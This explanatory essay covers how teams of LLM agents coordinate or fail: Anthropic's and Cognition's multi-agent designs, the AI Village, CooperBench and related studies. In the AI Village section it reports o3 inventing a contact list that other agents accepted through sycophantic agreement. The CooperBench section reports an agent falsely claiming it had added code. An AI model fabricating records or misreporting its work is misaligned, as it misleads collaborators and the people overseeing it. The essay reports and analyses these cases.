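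Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write more precise assignments. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, each assignment had to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The subagents had duplicated searches because neither had information about what the other was looking for. Assignments that didn't overlap were enough to fix this, without either subagent having to read the other's trace.

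The 90.2 percent figure is weaker evidence for separate contexts than it seems, because the team may have won partly by processing more text. Anthropic says such teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that they use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

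Later comparisons of single agents and teams have had mixed results. In April 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford found that a single agent matched or beat a team with the same computing budget, according to Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*. But in financial analysis, Google researchers found that agents working separately did 57 percent better than one agent, and agents under a coordinator did 80 percent better, according to Fortune (2025). How well a team does clearly depends on the kind of task and on whether a coordinator divides the work.

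### Reading in parallel and writing in parallel

Differences in the subagents' tasks explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, whereas those in Cognition's example write. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that reading is easier to divide, because conflicting written work is much harder to reconcile than overlapping searches. Two agents that read the same web page waste some effort, but if two agents write incompatible code, someone has to fix it. Even in Anthropic's system, one agent wrote the final report.

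Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* makes a similar distinction between two Anthropic products. The research subagents do not change a shared environment, but several instances of Claude Code can change the same repository and interfere with one another. Anthropic had also cautioned that its approach suited coding less well, because coding involves more tightly connected work.

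Floyd blames this connectedness, or coupling, rather than a lack of context. A bird has to match its background, whereas the list of one company's directors doesn't have to match another's. Floyd seems right about when a team needs to coordinate, but the two explanations are compatible, since the bird and the background clash both because they are coupled and because each subagent doesn't know what the other decided.

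Yan's example is an illustration, not an experiment, so it can't show how often agents' parallel decisions conflict. CooperBench, a 2026 benchmark for pairs of coding agents, tests this directly. Yan's example also doesn't show that agents would use full traces well. The agent that answered 14 hours had just reviewed a correct solution in its context. Full traces are also long, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when they gave it four rounds of conversation at once.

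Anthropic's experience shows that agents can do useful work together without seeing one another's traces, as long as someone can divide the job in advance into parts that don't depend on each other. This is a narrower finding than Anthropic's headline figure suggests.

### How both companies revised their advice

Yan still held his position in September 2025. In a session described in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the objection was that dividing a coding task loses critical information, as in a game of telephone. But on 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used a few multi-agent arrangements. The company's blog summarises Yan's new view that a narrower class of systems works, in which agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that many agents may investigate or advise,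 but only one at a time should change the code.

gu-log lists three arrangements that Cognition uses. One is a review loop, in which a reviewing agent examines code in a clean context, without the history of how the code came about. Cognition reports that it catches two bugs per proposed change on average, and that 58 percent of them are severe, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. This is a clear exception to the advice of 2025. A reviewer with the author's whole trace would also have the author's reasons for believing that the code works, and might be too ready to accept them. The figures don't test that explanation, since they include no comparison with a reviewer that had the trace.

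In the second arrangement, an agent consults another leading model, a "smart friend". Cognition still favours sharing as much context as possible here.

The third is a manager that divides a large job among several copies of Devin. Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* explains that each copy starts with a clean context because, as material accumulates in one long session, the agent loses focus and its work gets worse. The concern here is that an agent will give facts too little weight, whereas in the Flappy Bird example the facts were missing. Each copy also has its own virtual machine, so they can all write code in parallel without overwriting one another's files. The manager resolves any conflicts when it assembles the results. The rule about single-threaded writing seems to apply here to assembling the results rather than to all the coding. ZenML notes that training models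 to communicate and delegate well remains a challenge.

Anthropic's advice has become more cautious about when to use a team. According to a guide summarised by gu-log, a team is justified when irrelevant material would clutter a single context, when work can proceed in parallel, or when parts of the job need specialists. The reported gains are also smaller. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by 2.8 percent over the best single-agent runs. The earlier 90.2 percent gain came from a different test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer one suggests that a team may add little to a strong single agent.

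In April 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers who do want a team start with a lead agent and subagents in most cases. It also advised dividing work by the context each agent needs rather than by the type of work. By that rule, one agent should probably make both the bird and the background.

Anthropic now recommends a shared store for research in which agents need one another's findings as they arise. This is closer to Cognition's original advice, but Anthropic warns that two agents sharing a store may still investigate the same lead or pursue contradictory approaches. Locks and version control can deal with duplicated work and simultaneous edits, but they don't stop two agents from responding to each other's notes indefinitely. The team therefore also needs a time limit, a rule for stopping when nothing new turns up, or an agent assigned to end the search.

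## Why agents reading one group chat act differently

The AI Village is an experiment in which agents share a chat and usually have no lead agent to divide the work. AI Digest, a research group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Kozobarich (2026), who followed the project from outside, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it had 27 by 2026. The agents run on models from several companies. Each has its own computer, and most weeks they share a goal, such as organising an event.

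### Duplicated work and disputed facts in the AI Village

On 13 June 2026, some of the agents were helping to run a public event in San Francisco. The human organiser asked them for a one-page guide for two friends who would help with the demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one within minutes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced that it had made the same file. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, agents duplicated each other's work like this several times that day.

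Both agents had the request, but apparently neither knew that the other had started. They did better that day on another job, clearing test entries from a website. Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed the task, and GPT-5.5 wrote a script as a fallback but said it would leave it alone until someone requested it.

AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes a larger case of duplicated work from February 2026. About nine agents started on the same task at once, writing a standard notice about safety rules for the project's websites. Some submitted competing pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository). The agents then split about evenly over whether a pull request from GPT-5.2 existed. It turned out to be visible only to logged-in users, so each agent may have been correctly reporting what it could see.

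Three days later, about a dozen agents added 211 entries to a single file in one day, mostly without trouble. Before writing, each agent reserved a range of entry numbers in the chat ("IDs 437-445 are mine, stand by"). It also fetched the latest version of the file before uploading its own changes.

In another episode, the agents were unsure whether a decision still stood. In January 2026, the organisers told them to elect a leader, who would choose the week's goal. DeepSeek-V3.2 won after a three-way tie and a runoff. The next day, a banner still told everyone to elect a leader, and the agents were confused about whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term lasted a week. Yet three days later they held another election, which DeepSeek won nine to nil, according to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*

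Claude models wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. They also don't show exactly what each agent had in its context when it acted. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often or why. Controlled experiments are better evidence about the causes.

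### The same chat in different contexts

The chat is only part of what a Village agent reads. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each prompt starts with basic information about the agent's situation and tools. The agent's memory, a text it has written for itself, comes next, followed by recent chat messages and the agent's own recent actions and thoughts. The prompt also includes a reminder of the current goal, which is probably the banner that confused the agents after the election. Some agents get extra instructions, such as the Gemini agents' reminder to check a button's coordinates before clicking it.

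Language models combine information from different parts of the context through a mechanism called attention, so their internal representation of each word depends on the text before it. The same chat message can therefore have different effects after different instructions. Attention assigns numerical weights to earlier pieces of text, but these weights don't measure understanding. A sentence with a low weight can still affect the output indirectly, through later words whose representations already include information from it.

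Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example with people in *Illusion of Alignment*. A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old Lua codebase, but the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, its modern successor, and nothing in their conversation reveals that they meant different things.

To study such cases, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write conversations between two people whose private notes gave them different goals and assumptions. GPT-5.4 put disagreements in these notes and kept the speakers from debating them openly. Gemini 3 Flash then answered multiple-choice questions about each conversation, once as each participant. It saw the same transcript both times, but with that participant's private notes and unspoken thoughts.

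When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, about 45 percent of them drew different answers that exposed a planted disagreement, not counting questions that exposed a disagreement nobody had planted. One model gave both sets of answers, so two agents can read a transcript differently even when they are instances of the same model. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the private notes to conflict.

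Only about a quarter of the planted disagreements concerned the meaning of a term, so a glossary wouldn't have resolved most of them. The rest were about things like the criteria for success, the scope of the work, the participants' assumptions and how to proceed.

### Terms that only the writer knows

The writer of a message also has a private context, and may use words that make sense only to someone who has seen it. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies* looked for this in the replies agents send after working on a task. Eight current models worked on two research and two business projects. They exchanged 15 messages per project with a scripted requester, who saw their replies but not their searches, notes or tool results.

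A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each reply from the requester's position. It listed the questions a requester would need answered to understand the reply, then looked for the answers in the reply and in everything the requester had already seen. A reply failed if any question had no answer, or if the reply was in the wrong language or didn't address the request. The model's verdicts agreed with the majority of five human annotators about as well as an individual annotator's did (κ = 0.60).

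By this test, 54 percent of the 480 replies failed. The failure rate ranged from 30 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 reported that a result matched "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was an identifier from its literature search that the requester had never seen. References to material the requester had not seen appeared in more than 40 percent of the failed replies, and so did labels the agents had made up during their work. After three or more rounds of tool use, the failure rate was 70 percent.

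These replies were for a person, so applying the result to teams of agents is an inference. But an agent reading "R07" in a group chat would have the same problem unless it had also seen the writer's search results, and two agents might guess different papers. Sharing full traces, as Cognition advised, could prevent this but would make the context much longer.

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* reports a follow-up test in which specifying what a reply must contain lowered the failure rate from 52 to 43 percent. Having a second model rewrite the replies to meet the same requirements lowered the rate to 36 percent. Telling the agent only who would read the reply didn't help.

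### Instructions that have changed

A long chat often contains old versions of a decision along with the current one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a model working alone. The paper cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues, which showed that models can lose track of a task when a user reveals it gradually. The 2026 experiment also had users change their minds.

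Zhang and colleagues took tasks that a program or a fixed scoring method could grade, including coding, mathematics and database queries. They turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user changed the request. The user might ask for one programming language and then another, or add a constraint and later withdraw it. They kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asked for the answer without repeating the final version of the request.

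Eight models fully solved 58 to 64 percent of 125 test tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but only 18 to 26 percent in the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59 to 18 percent. The conversations contained everything needed to work out the final request, so the models evidently gave too little weight to some parts or too much to parts that no longer applied.

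The conversations with more changes were also longer, averaging 37 turns at the hardest level and 13 at the easiest in a preliminary test. To check whether length was the problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes. They averaged 0.734 on a scale from 0 to 1 that includes partial credit, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversations with changes.

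Length alone therefore did little harm here, even though the request came at the very beginning, before all the other turns. But a few dozen turns is short compared with days of messages in the AI Village, where length and position could still have larger effects. GPT-4o's loss of accuracy with four rounds of picture descriptions, mentioned earlier, also came from a record full of similar, competing descriptions, so competing material may matter more than length.

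Repeating the final request at the end of the conversation seems to help. In a further test, a model used tools in simulated services such as food delivery. Its partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when it had to work out the final request from the conversation than when it received the request directly. The gap disappeared when the user restated the request in the closing turns, but the share of tasks completed perfectly didn't change.

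The experiment tested one agent at a time, so applying its results to teams is an inference. Suppose two agents each have a 70 percent chance of following the latest version of an instruction, independently of each other. In 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), one will follow it and the other won't, so their actions will conflict even though both have the correction in their contexts. In practice, their mistakes may not be independent, particularly if they are instances of the same model.

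Agents in the Village once neglected a correction together. In September 2025, the organisers asked the agents to hold debates, but many became preoccupied with supposed bugs in the software. The organisers reminded them of the goal and said that nearly all such reports had turned out to be the agents' own mistakes. By the end of the week, the agents had stopped debating and were documenting bugs full-time, according to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*. They couldn't reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they tested.

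An assumption Gemini 2.5 had formed earlier may have contributed. Tekofsky recounts that the agent had recorded repeated interface errors in its memory during a previous competition and came to expect its next misclick to be another system bug. The agent's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

After about 40 actions, a Village agent is encouraged to note what it wants to remember and start a new session. When its memory gets too long, the agent has to condense it. Each agent does this separately, so one may keep a constraint from the chat that another drops. The second agent then no longer knows about the constraint unless something reminds it.

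Forgetting can lead agents to repeat work. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 replied twice to some comments on its blog because it didn't realise it had already answered them, according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*. At the San Francisco event, Kimi K2.6 missed a cue in a live demonstration and later explained that it had updated its memory from stale information partway through.

Kozobarich describes a second problem, harder to notice, in which a summary may keep a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" but lose the doubts that went with it. The agent then treats the matter as settled, and if it repeats the conclusion in the chat, other agents may build on it. The Village's agents can search the full history, but Kozobarich observes that they produce extensive records and seldom consult them.

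Zhang and colleagues tested whether condensing a conversation helps a model deal with changed instructions. They used two existing harnesses: Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases. They also built StateForge, in which a model keeps a list of the requirements that still apply and removes those the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions based on them. Qwen3.5-122B did the tasks in all three systems, and the conversations were of medium difficulty.

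| What the model had to work from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and a correct list of final requirements | 0.549 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list of requirements | 0.467 |
| A history compacted by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| A history summarised by Deep Agents | 0.354 |

The two ordinary methods made little difference. A summary can keep both the old instruction and its replacement, so the model must still work out which one applies. It can also keep a plan that made sense only under the old instruction. StateForge did better because it addressed these problems directly.

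Even with a fully correct list of the requirements in its context, the model scored far lower than when it had the request alone, apparently because the old conversation was still influencing its answers. For a team, this suggests that posting an up-to-date statement of a decision will help but may not fully remove the influence of the earlier discussion.

Constraints can also disappear from an agent's context during compaction. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies* cites a 2026 study by Chen, which found that pinning the constraints so that they stayed in the context reduced violations after compaction, but that prompts marking the source of each piece of text did not.

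### Chance and differences between models

Two instances of one model can respond differently even if their contexts are identical. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each instance then continues from the token picked for it. In the earlier example of the release and the database, one instance might begin its reasoning with "there are two steps here" and another with "everything depends on the tests", and these openings could easily shape the rest of their reasoning.

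Always choosing the most probable token doesn't completely remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. The order may depend on what other requests the machine is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model chooses.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, chance affected short answers much less than the private notes did. The simulated participants' single answers matched their majority answers over repeated attempts. When the researchers shuffled the order of the questions and the options, more than 92 percent of the questions still produced the same result, whether agreement or disagreement. Chance could matter more for an agent that takes dozens of actions, because an early difference affects everything that follows, but the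 experiment didn't test this.

Different models can also interpret the same input differently. At the San Francisco event, a visitor held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash said a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. The Village can't show how much of such disagreement comes from the models themselves, because it normally has only one instance of each, and every instance has its own accumulated memory.

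### Asking each agent separately

The three answers about the coat hanger were easy to compare because each agent had to say what it saw. When agents work together in a group chat, they often reply only "Understood", which can hide differences in how they read the conversation. A direct way to check for these differences is to ask each agent separately what the group decided, who is responsible for each part and what would change the decision. The agents shouldn't see one another's answers before giving their own, since they might copy them.

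One question about the manager's instruction to "hold the release unless the tests pass, then migrate the database" could be when to migrate. From a list of options, B would choose "now", A "as soon as the tests pass" and C "only after the release". Asking who is repairing the failing test would show that A and C both think it is their job. If the agents were asked what would make them change their plans, B wouldn't mention the tests.

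Liu and colleagues' method works similarly. A model reads the transcript and the participants' public roles, then writes multiple-choice questions that the participants might answer differently. Each participant answers alone. Because the options are fixed, the program only has to check whether the answers differ, so no model has to judge whether differently worded replies disagree.

They compared this with asking a model to list the hidden disagreements in a transcript. They scored both methods by F1, a measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of questions or guesses that identified a planted disagreement, and recall is the share of planted disagreements found. All nine models scored higher with multiple-choice questions, where the best score was 49.5 percent, compared with 34 percent for listing disagreements.

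The main difficulty was guessing what the participants hadn't said. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49.5 to 82 percent when it could also read their private goals and assumptions. With the same information, the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 76 percent, well above any larger model that lacked it. People running a team of agents can often inspect each agent's instructions and memory. A question writer with access to these should find disagreements more easily, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this with real agent teams.

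A version of Qwen3-8B trained to write better questions from the public transcript alone scored 51.8 percent, which wasn't significantly different from GPT-5.4's result. All these figures come from artificial two-person conversations in English, written by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also judged whether a question had exposed a planted disagreement, though human annotators and a Gemini model checked the quality of the test set.

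A study of 18 real working meetings with 43 participants is more convincing. After each meeting, the participants separately answered questions from three models without knowing which model wrote which questions. They then marked whether each difference in their answers was a genuine disagreement they hadn't already discussed. The trained model found an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, versus 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Participants judged 94.5 percent of the differences it exposed to be valid.

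The trained model still found only about 53 percent of the 87 distinct disagreements that at least one of the three models found. Its true detection rate was probably lower, because the count leaves out any disagreements that all three missed.

The questions also improved agent teams. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Qwen3-8B agents write code, and gave them another round of discussion if their answers to the questions differed. The share of problems solved rose from 21.6 percent with ordinary discussion to 25 percent. On HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds facts that the others need, the share rose from 24.6 to 35.4 percent. Simply asking the agents to reconsider whether they disagreed gave 21 percent on the coding test and 26.2 percent on HiddenBench. The questions also improved the scores of GPT-5.4 teams, by 2.7 points on the coding test and 7.6 on HiddenBench.

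Extra discussion alone doesn't explain the gains. On HiddenBench, questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B led to further discussion just as often as the trained model's questions, but raised the score by only 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for the trained model's. The benefit on that test may have come mainly from bringing out facts that some agents lacked, since HiddenBench divides the facts among them. The coding test is closer to the case where agents read a shared record differently, and the gain there was smaller.

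Comparing agents' answers can't expose a mistake that they all share. While the Village's agents were organising an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Tekofsky reports that belief in the list spread to every agent through sycophantic agreement and wasted more than eight hours. If someone had asked each agent separately whether the list existed, they would probably all have said yes, so exposing the mistake would have required asking for the list itself.

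## Coding agents that duplicate work and overwrite each other

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of coding agents run into conflicts like the one in Walden Yan's Flappy Bird example. Each agent had to add its own feature to the same repository, and the two could message each other. The researchers then combined the two agents' code and tested both features.

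### Two features in one repository

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Eight of the researchers, all with experience as software engineers, started from real changes to these libraries and added features that other developers could plausibly have wanted at the same time. They wrote tests for every feature and checked that each set of features was compatible by writing a single solution that passed all its tests. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they often affect the same code. In 77 percent of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions conflict.

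Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, can combine two sets of changes automatically if they affect different parts of a file. If they affect the same or neighbouring lines, Git reports a *merge conflict*, and someone has to decide what the combined version should be.

Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked on its own copy of the repository. Neither could see the other's code. Each could take up to 100 actions, editing files, running commands and writing to its partner in ordinary language at any time. The harness put each message into the recipient's context before its next step. The prompt warned both agents about merge conflicts and told them to agree on exact files and line numbers.

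When both agents had finished, the researchers merged the two sets of changes. If a plain Git merge didn't produce code that passed the tests, they tried keeping both sides' lines wherever there was a conflict, and then tried a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. In the single-agent baseline, one agent implemented both features.

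| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of the two best models succeeded at roughly a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of one agent working alone. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, which is partly to be expected, since a pair can't lose much on tasks that a single agent also fails. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If each extra agent meant another feature to build, some of that decline would come from having more tests to pass.

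In the version of the paper presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. So dividing the work doesn't by itself explain the agents' failures. Weak programming doesn't explain them either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone.

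### Fewer merge conflicts but no more successes

Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but made almost no difference to the success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9 percent of the time with or without messages, and Claude pairs did slightly better without them. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

The way the researchers merged the code is part of the explanation. With a plain Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20 percent of tasks if they could send messages and in 14 percent if they couldn't. When the researchers also tried resolving conflicts by keeping both sides' lines, both figures rose to about 27 percent. A simple rule could therefore have resolved many of the conflicts that the messages prevented.

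The content of the agents' messages explains the rest. Khatua and colleagues distinguish *spatial coordination*, agreeing on who edits which lines, from *semantic coordination*, agreeing on what the code should do. The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the others, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names. But changes to different lines can still be incompatible. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 577,045 cases in which two pieces of work overlapped, warns that two pull requests can merge cleanly as text and still break the program.

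One pair of agents in CooperBench worked on Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` function sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same list of parameters, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its version. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, when it should have been off. The agents never resolved the discrepancy, and the task failed.

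Khatua and colleagues conclude that one message stating the correct default would have prevented the failure. Perhaps it would have, but the first agent, at least, already knew the correct default. It gave that fact too little weight, and apparently didn't object when its partner reported the opposite.

### Ignored plans, broken promises and unanswered questions

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and sorted them into three groups.

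The largest group, at 42 percent, is called failures of *expectation*, in which one agent clearly stated what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't. In one pair, agent A announced that it would edit a file called prompts.py and call a function that agent B was writing. B replied with the exact place where it would insert its code. The merge still failed because A had written its part as though B's code wouldn't exist.

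Failures of expectation often lead to duplicated work and overwriting. In another pair, A was adding a pattern to recognise a type of identifier enclosed in curly braces. It warned B that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict, but B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. The merge kept B's version, which left out the braces, so the tests of A's feature failed.

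Failures of *commitment* made up 32 percent. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file, to run before anything else in the function. It later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. The other agent had relied on the report and couldn't verify it because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

The remaining 26 percent were failures of *communication*. In the researchers' example, A asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" B never answered, and both kept working from assumptions that might not have matched.

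In expectation failures, the agent had its partner's plan in its context but gave it too little weight. When a question goes unanswered, the agent that asked is missing information because it never learns what its partner prefers. Broken commitments involve both problems, since the agent that made the promise neglected something in its own context and its partner had a false report instead of the fact. Underweighting was therefore at least as common as missing information among these failures, although the percentages are rough because there were only 50 records.

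Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's code has to trust the partner's description of it. This is only a hypothesis, and carelessness would look much the same in the records.

Some successful pairs coordinated well, though such behaviour was rare. They divided a file at specific line numbers, or one agent described two complete plans and the other chose between them. Dividing up roles worked when both agents confirmed the division. Clark and Brennan similarly argue that a contribution to a conversation needs an acceptance phase. Khatua and colleagues recommend making commitments checkable, for example by pasting a function's first line into a message so that the partner can see its exact name and parameters.

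### Results with newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025, and later models do better. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published results on its website for GPT-5.5 agents that also shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's changes. Pairs passed 51 percent of the tasks, and a single agent passed 56 percent. The gap is much smaller than in January, but the newer model may not account for all of the improvement because the set-up also changed.

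Access to each other's code created a new problem, with both agents submitting identical changes in 32 percent of pairs. CooperBench reports that these agents had fetched each other's work and both ended up with the code for one feature, losing the other. Only 13 percent of pairs produced changes that merged cleanly, and after a conflict the evaluation used only the first agent's version. So in at least 38 percent of all pairs, the attempt passed because one agent's version already contained both features.

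A more structured team passed 61 percent of the tasks, five percentage points more than a single agent. Its two agents shared a task list and a scratchpad, and one of them, the lead, combined the work before submitting it. In trials on about 50 tasks, removing the scratchpad cut passes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut them to 20. The shared notes evidently helped, unlike the messages in the January experiment. However, the teams were slower than a single agent because the lead kept working for about two minutes after its teammate finished.

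CooperBench's agents know that they have a partner, but in a large company, two developers may each give an agent a job without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 155 pairs of requests. In complementary pairs, the agents' code has to fit together. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, the changes merge cleanly but the program fails. In contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, but another solution satisfies both requests.

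Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of these pairs, with the following success rates.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% |
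| In parallel, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of other models and harnesses showed the same general pattern. Programming ability can't explain it, because a single agent with all the tests succeeded at 98 percent of the contradictory pairs. Opus 4.8 agents working in parallel succeeded at only 38 percent, even when they could run the final tests for their own requests.

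Agents in this experiment had to fetch their messages. They left about a third unread, and read less than a quarter before they started editing. Most of the messages concerned the right part of the code, and agents often reached a concrete agreement. Some pairs that agreed still failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other.

Giving each agent its partner's request raised success on contradictory pairs from 20 to 56 percent, so missing information seems to have mattered a great deal. These agents were also told to solve both problems together, which may account for some of the gain. In conversation, they usually assigned the disputed code to one agent, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from 67 to 18 percent.

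In experiments where agents worked one after the other, Mediratta and colleagues sometimes provided the history of earlier edits as well as the current code. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30 percent of hand-offs with the history and 15 percent without it. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without it, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. This complicates Yan's advice to share full traces.

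### Groups of agents building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with much larger groups. Between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a repository. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others had prescribed types of team, such as programmers and play testers, or a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling.

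Anthropic compared five models on two measures. The *merge fraction* is the share of pull requests that the agents had merged into the main version by the end. The *code-sharing score* shows how much an agent worked on files that other agents also wrote. If an agent wrote a share *w* of the code in a file, its code sharing for that file is the remainder, 1 − *w*. Its overall score is the average across files, with each file weighted by *w*:

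*S* = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*.

Suppose an agent wrote all of one file and a quarter of another. Its code sharing is 0 for the first file and 0.75 for the second, and its overall score is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25 = 0.15. Scores range from 0 for an agent that never touches a shared file to nearly 1 for one that makes only small additions to other agents' files. Anthropic used the median agent's score in each group.

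The oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and closed few of them. A pull request is based on the code at one moment, so if another agent's changes to the same lines are merged first, someone has to rework the request before it can be merged. These agents tended to abandon such requests. The problem got much worse in larger groups, presumably because more agents were changing each file.

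Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but their agents hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both merged a high fraction of its pull requests and had a relatively high code-sharing score, though code sharing was low for every model. Anthropic doesn't explain why Sonnet 5 differed.

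Keeping to separate files often makes sense, as separate assignments did for Anthropic's research subagents. It works less well for a game, whose parts have to fit together even if they are in different files. Because every group's game was poor, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working produces better software.

Working together was easier when the agents didn't depend on one another's results. In a separate experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Groups running Mythos Preview found 266, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage because it used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely. In the sections they both searched, the group and the independent agents found about as many flaws per token. But only 12 flaws turned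 up in both searches, so the group found many that the independent agents missed.

### When every agent makes the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, the agents all ran on the same model and started at the same time. Agents normally keep their changes apart by creating separate Git branches, which are named lines of work. Of the 30 agents, 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop", where MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works. Two agents picked at random had a 35 percent chance of both having chosen that name.

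The agents had probably read their situation in the same way, and sensibly, since a simple working version is a good place to start. But two agents can agree completely about what needs doing and still both try to do it, as agents A and C did in the earlier example when each decided to repair the failing test. Even common knowledge that the game needed a basic version first wouldn't determine which agent should write it.

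Agents need something to distinguish them from one another, such as a number assigned in advance, a staggered start, or a rule that the first agent to claim a job gets it. Agents in the AI Village, for example, reserved ranges of entry numbers before writing to a shared file. Chance alone may not create enough variety among instances of one model with nearly the same context. Communication isn't always enough either. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents that shared a forum to each create something impressive, and over half built one of the same two kinds of program. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models.

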